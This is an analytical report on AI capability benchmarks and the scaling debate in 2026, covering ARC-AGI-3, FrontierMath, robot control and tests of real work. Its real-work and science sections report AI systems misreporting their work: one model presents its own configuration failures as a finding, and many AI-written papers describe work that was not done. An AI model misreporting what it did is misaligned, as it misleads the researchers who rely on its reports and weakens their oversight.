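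ARC-AGI-3, the version made of small games, came out in March 2026. People can solve every game. The scores come from three ARC Prize publications from 2026: *ARC-AGI-3* (March, revised in April), *Claude Opus 5* (July) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September).

| Month of 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
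| September | GPT-6 Astra, setup with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

Only the last two rows compare the same model, and the 37-point difference between them comes entirely from software that manages the model's context. OpenAI used the higher figure to announce the model, but the standard setup gives a fairer comparison with other developers. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, which shows that models became able to work out unfamiliar rules by exploring. How much of this rise came from compute is unknown. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games after seeing the public examples.

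Epoch AI reports comparably fast progress on *Slay the Spire*, a commercial strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. They became more reliable and also able to do more.

### FrontierMath and original mathematics

AI models took little more than a year to solve the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost points for correct answers, but errors on that scale can't explain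 most of a 90-point rise.

The causes of Astra's result are hard to separate. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access, calls Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's data centre project, and a looped model generally passes text through some of the same layers more than once. If the description is right, OpenAI increased the compute and changed the design at the same time. OpenAI credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It also funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, though this is not evidence that it trained on them.

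FrontierMath problems have known answers, so high scores don't show that a model can find new mathematics. Research problems provide better evidence. Genewein and colleagues list several results from AI systems, including a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing. The models can't have copied these results, because they are new. It is harder to tell whether the methods are new, since mathematicians also solve most open problems by combining known techniques.

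These results also needed tools and a lot of inference. A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a system can try many times and keep the proofs that pass. Without a checker, unreliable attempts are much less useful. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

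### Why the ECI has grown faster since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This suggests that the switch to reasoning models mattered more than the steady growth in compute. The individual scores support this, but they also show that the comparison is not clear-cut.

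The 6-point figure averages two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 in February 2024. A year later, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. Models without reasoning gained about 11 points in their last year in the lead, close to the later rate of 14. Better data may be one reason.

Two DeepSeek models built on the same base allow a closer comparison. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. That gain is slightly more than a year's average progress for models without reasoning, and the RL needed for such a model used only a few per cent as much compute as pretraining. Most of the extra compute went into generating R1's longer answers.

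Because the Llama 3.1 models share a method, comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The 70-billion-parameter model used nearly nine times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter model and scored 125.5, up from 115.4. The 405-billion-parameter model used nearly six times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter model and scored 3.5 points higher. At these rates, compute growth of 4.5-fold a year would add roughly 3 to 7 points a year, at most half of the recent gain of 14 points a year. This is a crude estimate from older models, with wide error margins.

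More inference compute adds less. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which use more compute on each answer, scored 0.3 to 3 points higher than the ordinary versions, and the error margins overlap within each pair.

Researchers also disagree about what caused the most recent gains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam describes an investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, much of the acceleration depends on continued investment.

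Models can also improve while using less compute per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the test gives partial credit, so the higher score may not mean that the model finished more tasks. OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is even weaker, because Fable's score leaves out 9 of the 122 tasks.

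### Controlling robots

Robot control is a good test for abilities that developers did not specifically train. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also did better than most AI systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the model improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, general training carried over to a new field, but only Anthropic knows what was in the training data.

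*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an independent test in which Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Every model could steer the robot around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put away only five dishes. The models had trouble grasping objects.

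In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With improved control software, it succeeded in 10 of 10, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but someone who saw only the two success rates might easily have attributed the improvement to a better model.

### Tests of real work

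Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers train for them. Epoch AI therefore tried models on its own employees' work, an idea it first set out in *How close is AI to taking my job*. In the one-person trial described there, AI failed every task.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the trial to 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded six models by the standards they apply to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model, so every output would still have needed revision.

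The mistakes often involved judgement. In a small experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable crammed a chart with information even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's cleaner style. Both did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. This is direct evidence that a record benchmark score does not yet mean a model is reliable in open-ended work. But one employer's 11 tasks are a small sample, and the standard is strict. Models have already met it on one simple task, making charts, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got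 it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the test's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. The newer models were also run with better software, so the sixfold increase overstates what the models alone contributed. The difference between Fable and Opus is better evidence of the models' contribution if both used the same software.

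GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, is harder. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model initially scored 12%, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one task, the model has to find the relevant facts about a company takeover in around 2,000 files. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so a refusal could look like a lack of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after these first results, has taken the lead.

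In science, AI systems fall short partly because they misreport their work. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, but it also served as the judge, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of quality only about two thirds of the time.

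More computing time did not make the weaker models succeed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly despite working for an average of 19.5 hours per problem, while Astra's median was 1.3 hours. Extra inference helps only if a model can recognise when its work is wrong.

Naam finds a similar gap inside AI companies. By his adjusted figures, models at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Staff may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

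### What the critics and defenders of scaling now say

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He favours systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. The robot results partly support his view, since the models can plan a route but can hardly pick anything up. In 2023 he also argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers because their errors multiply. That argument has held up less well. It uses the same arithmetic as the 100-step example, but it assumes that error rates stay high and that models can't correct themselves.

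The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. He has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He sees models that write and run code as support for this view, and the results with proof checkers and control software fit it quite well. These results are less of a problem for scaling than he suggests, because better models also use those tools better.

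Sutskever last spoke at length in a November 2025 podcast interview, where he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. Another student practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well and has a better career. He thought developers choose RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score highly on benchmarks but make basic mistakes in practical work. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. In July 2026, Epoch AI found some support for his view that models learn less well than people: models that repeatedly played a complex board game showed little sign of learning from experience.

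Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so by his definition a high score that took enormous practice is weak evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, said in September that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 lasted only six months, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to invent, at least for tasks on a screen.

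Amodei made the clearest case for scaling on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He defended a view he has held since 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that can be scaled up. He sees RL as the same process with a new goal, and expects models to generalise once they train on enough different tasks, as they did in pretraining. He also thinks models may not need continual learning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space.

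Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They treat scaling as one of four routes beyond AGI and think current methods could reach their limits by 2030. But they point out that more compute would matter even without new abilities. If the compute cost of a task falls fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, so results that only a few companies can afford now would become widely available.

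Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, takes a position between the camps. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. In one trial, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this, so the model worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps. The method was plausibly not in the training data, but this is only an anecdote.

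Amodei and Sutskever disagree partly about what to call scaling. Amodei counts R1's gain over V3 as scaling because RL is one more stage that improves with compute, while Sutskever would call it a new recipe. They disagree more clearly about whether practice on thousands of tasks will eventually make models good at work that nobody trained them for. Independent tests on unfamiliar work would help settle this, especially if developers disclosed what they had trained on.

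### Predictions that failed

In January 2022, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even "GPT-5000" would not know it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that factual mistakes and unreliable reasoning would persist for years, but wrong that progress was stalling.

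Chollet's case is more mixed. When he launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, its organisers said that progress towards AGI had stalled and new ideas were needed. Six months later, o3 passed 75% on their test, and Chollet acknowledged this as a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. The stall ended much sooner than the organisers had expected, but ending it took a new method, as they had said it would.

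Optimists, by contrast, have mostly been wrong about how soon high scores would turn into finished work. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote just over 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic is presumably far ahead of most employers.

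In the original *AI 2027* scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, by late 2026 AI is completing software tasks that take people months. Naam cites an estimate that the best current models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, and even that figure is extrapolated from benchmark scores. The forecasters have since revised their dates.
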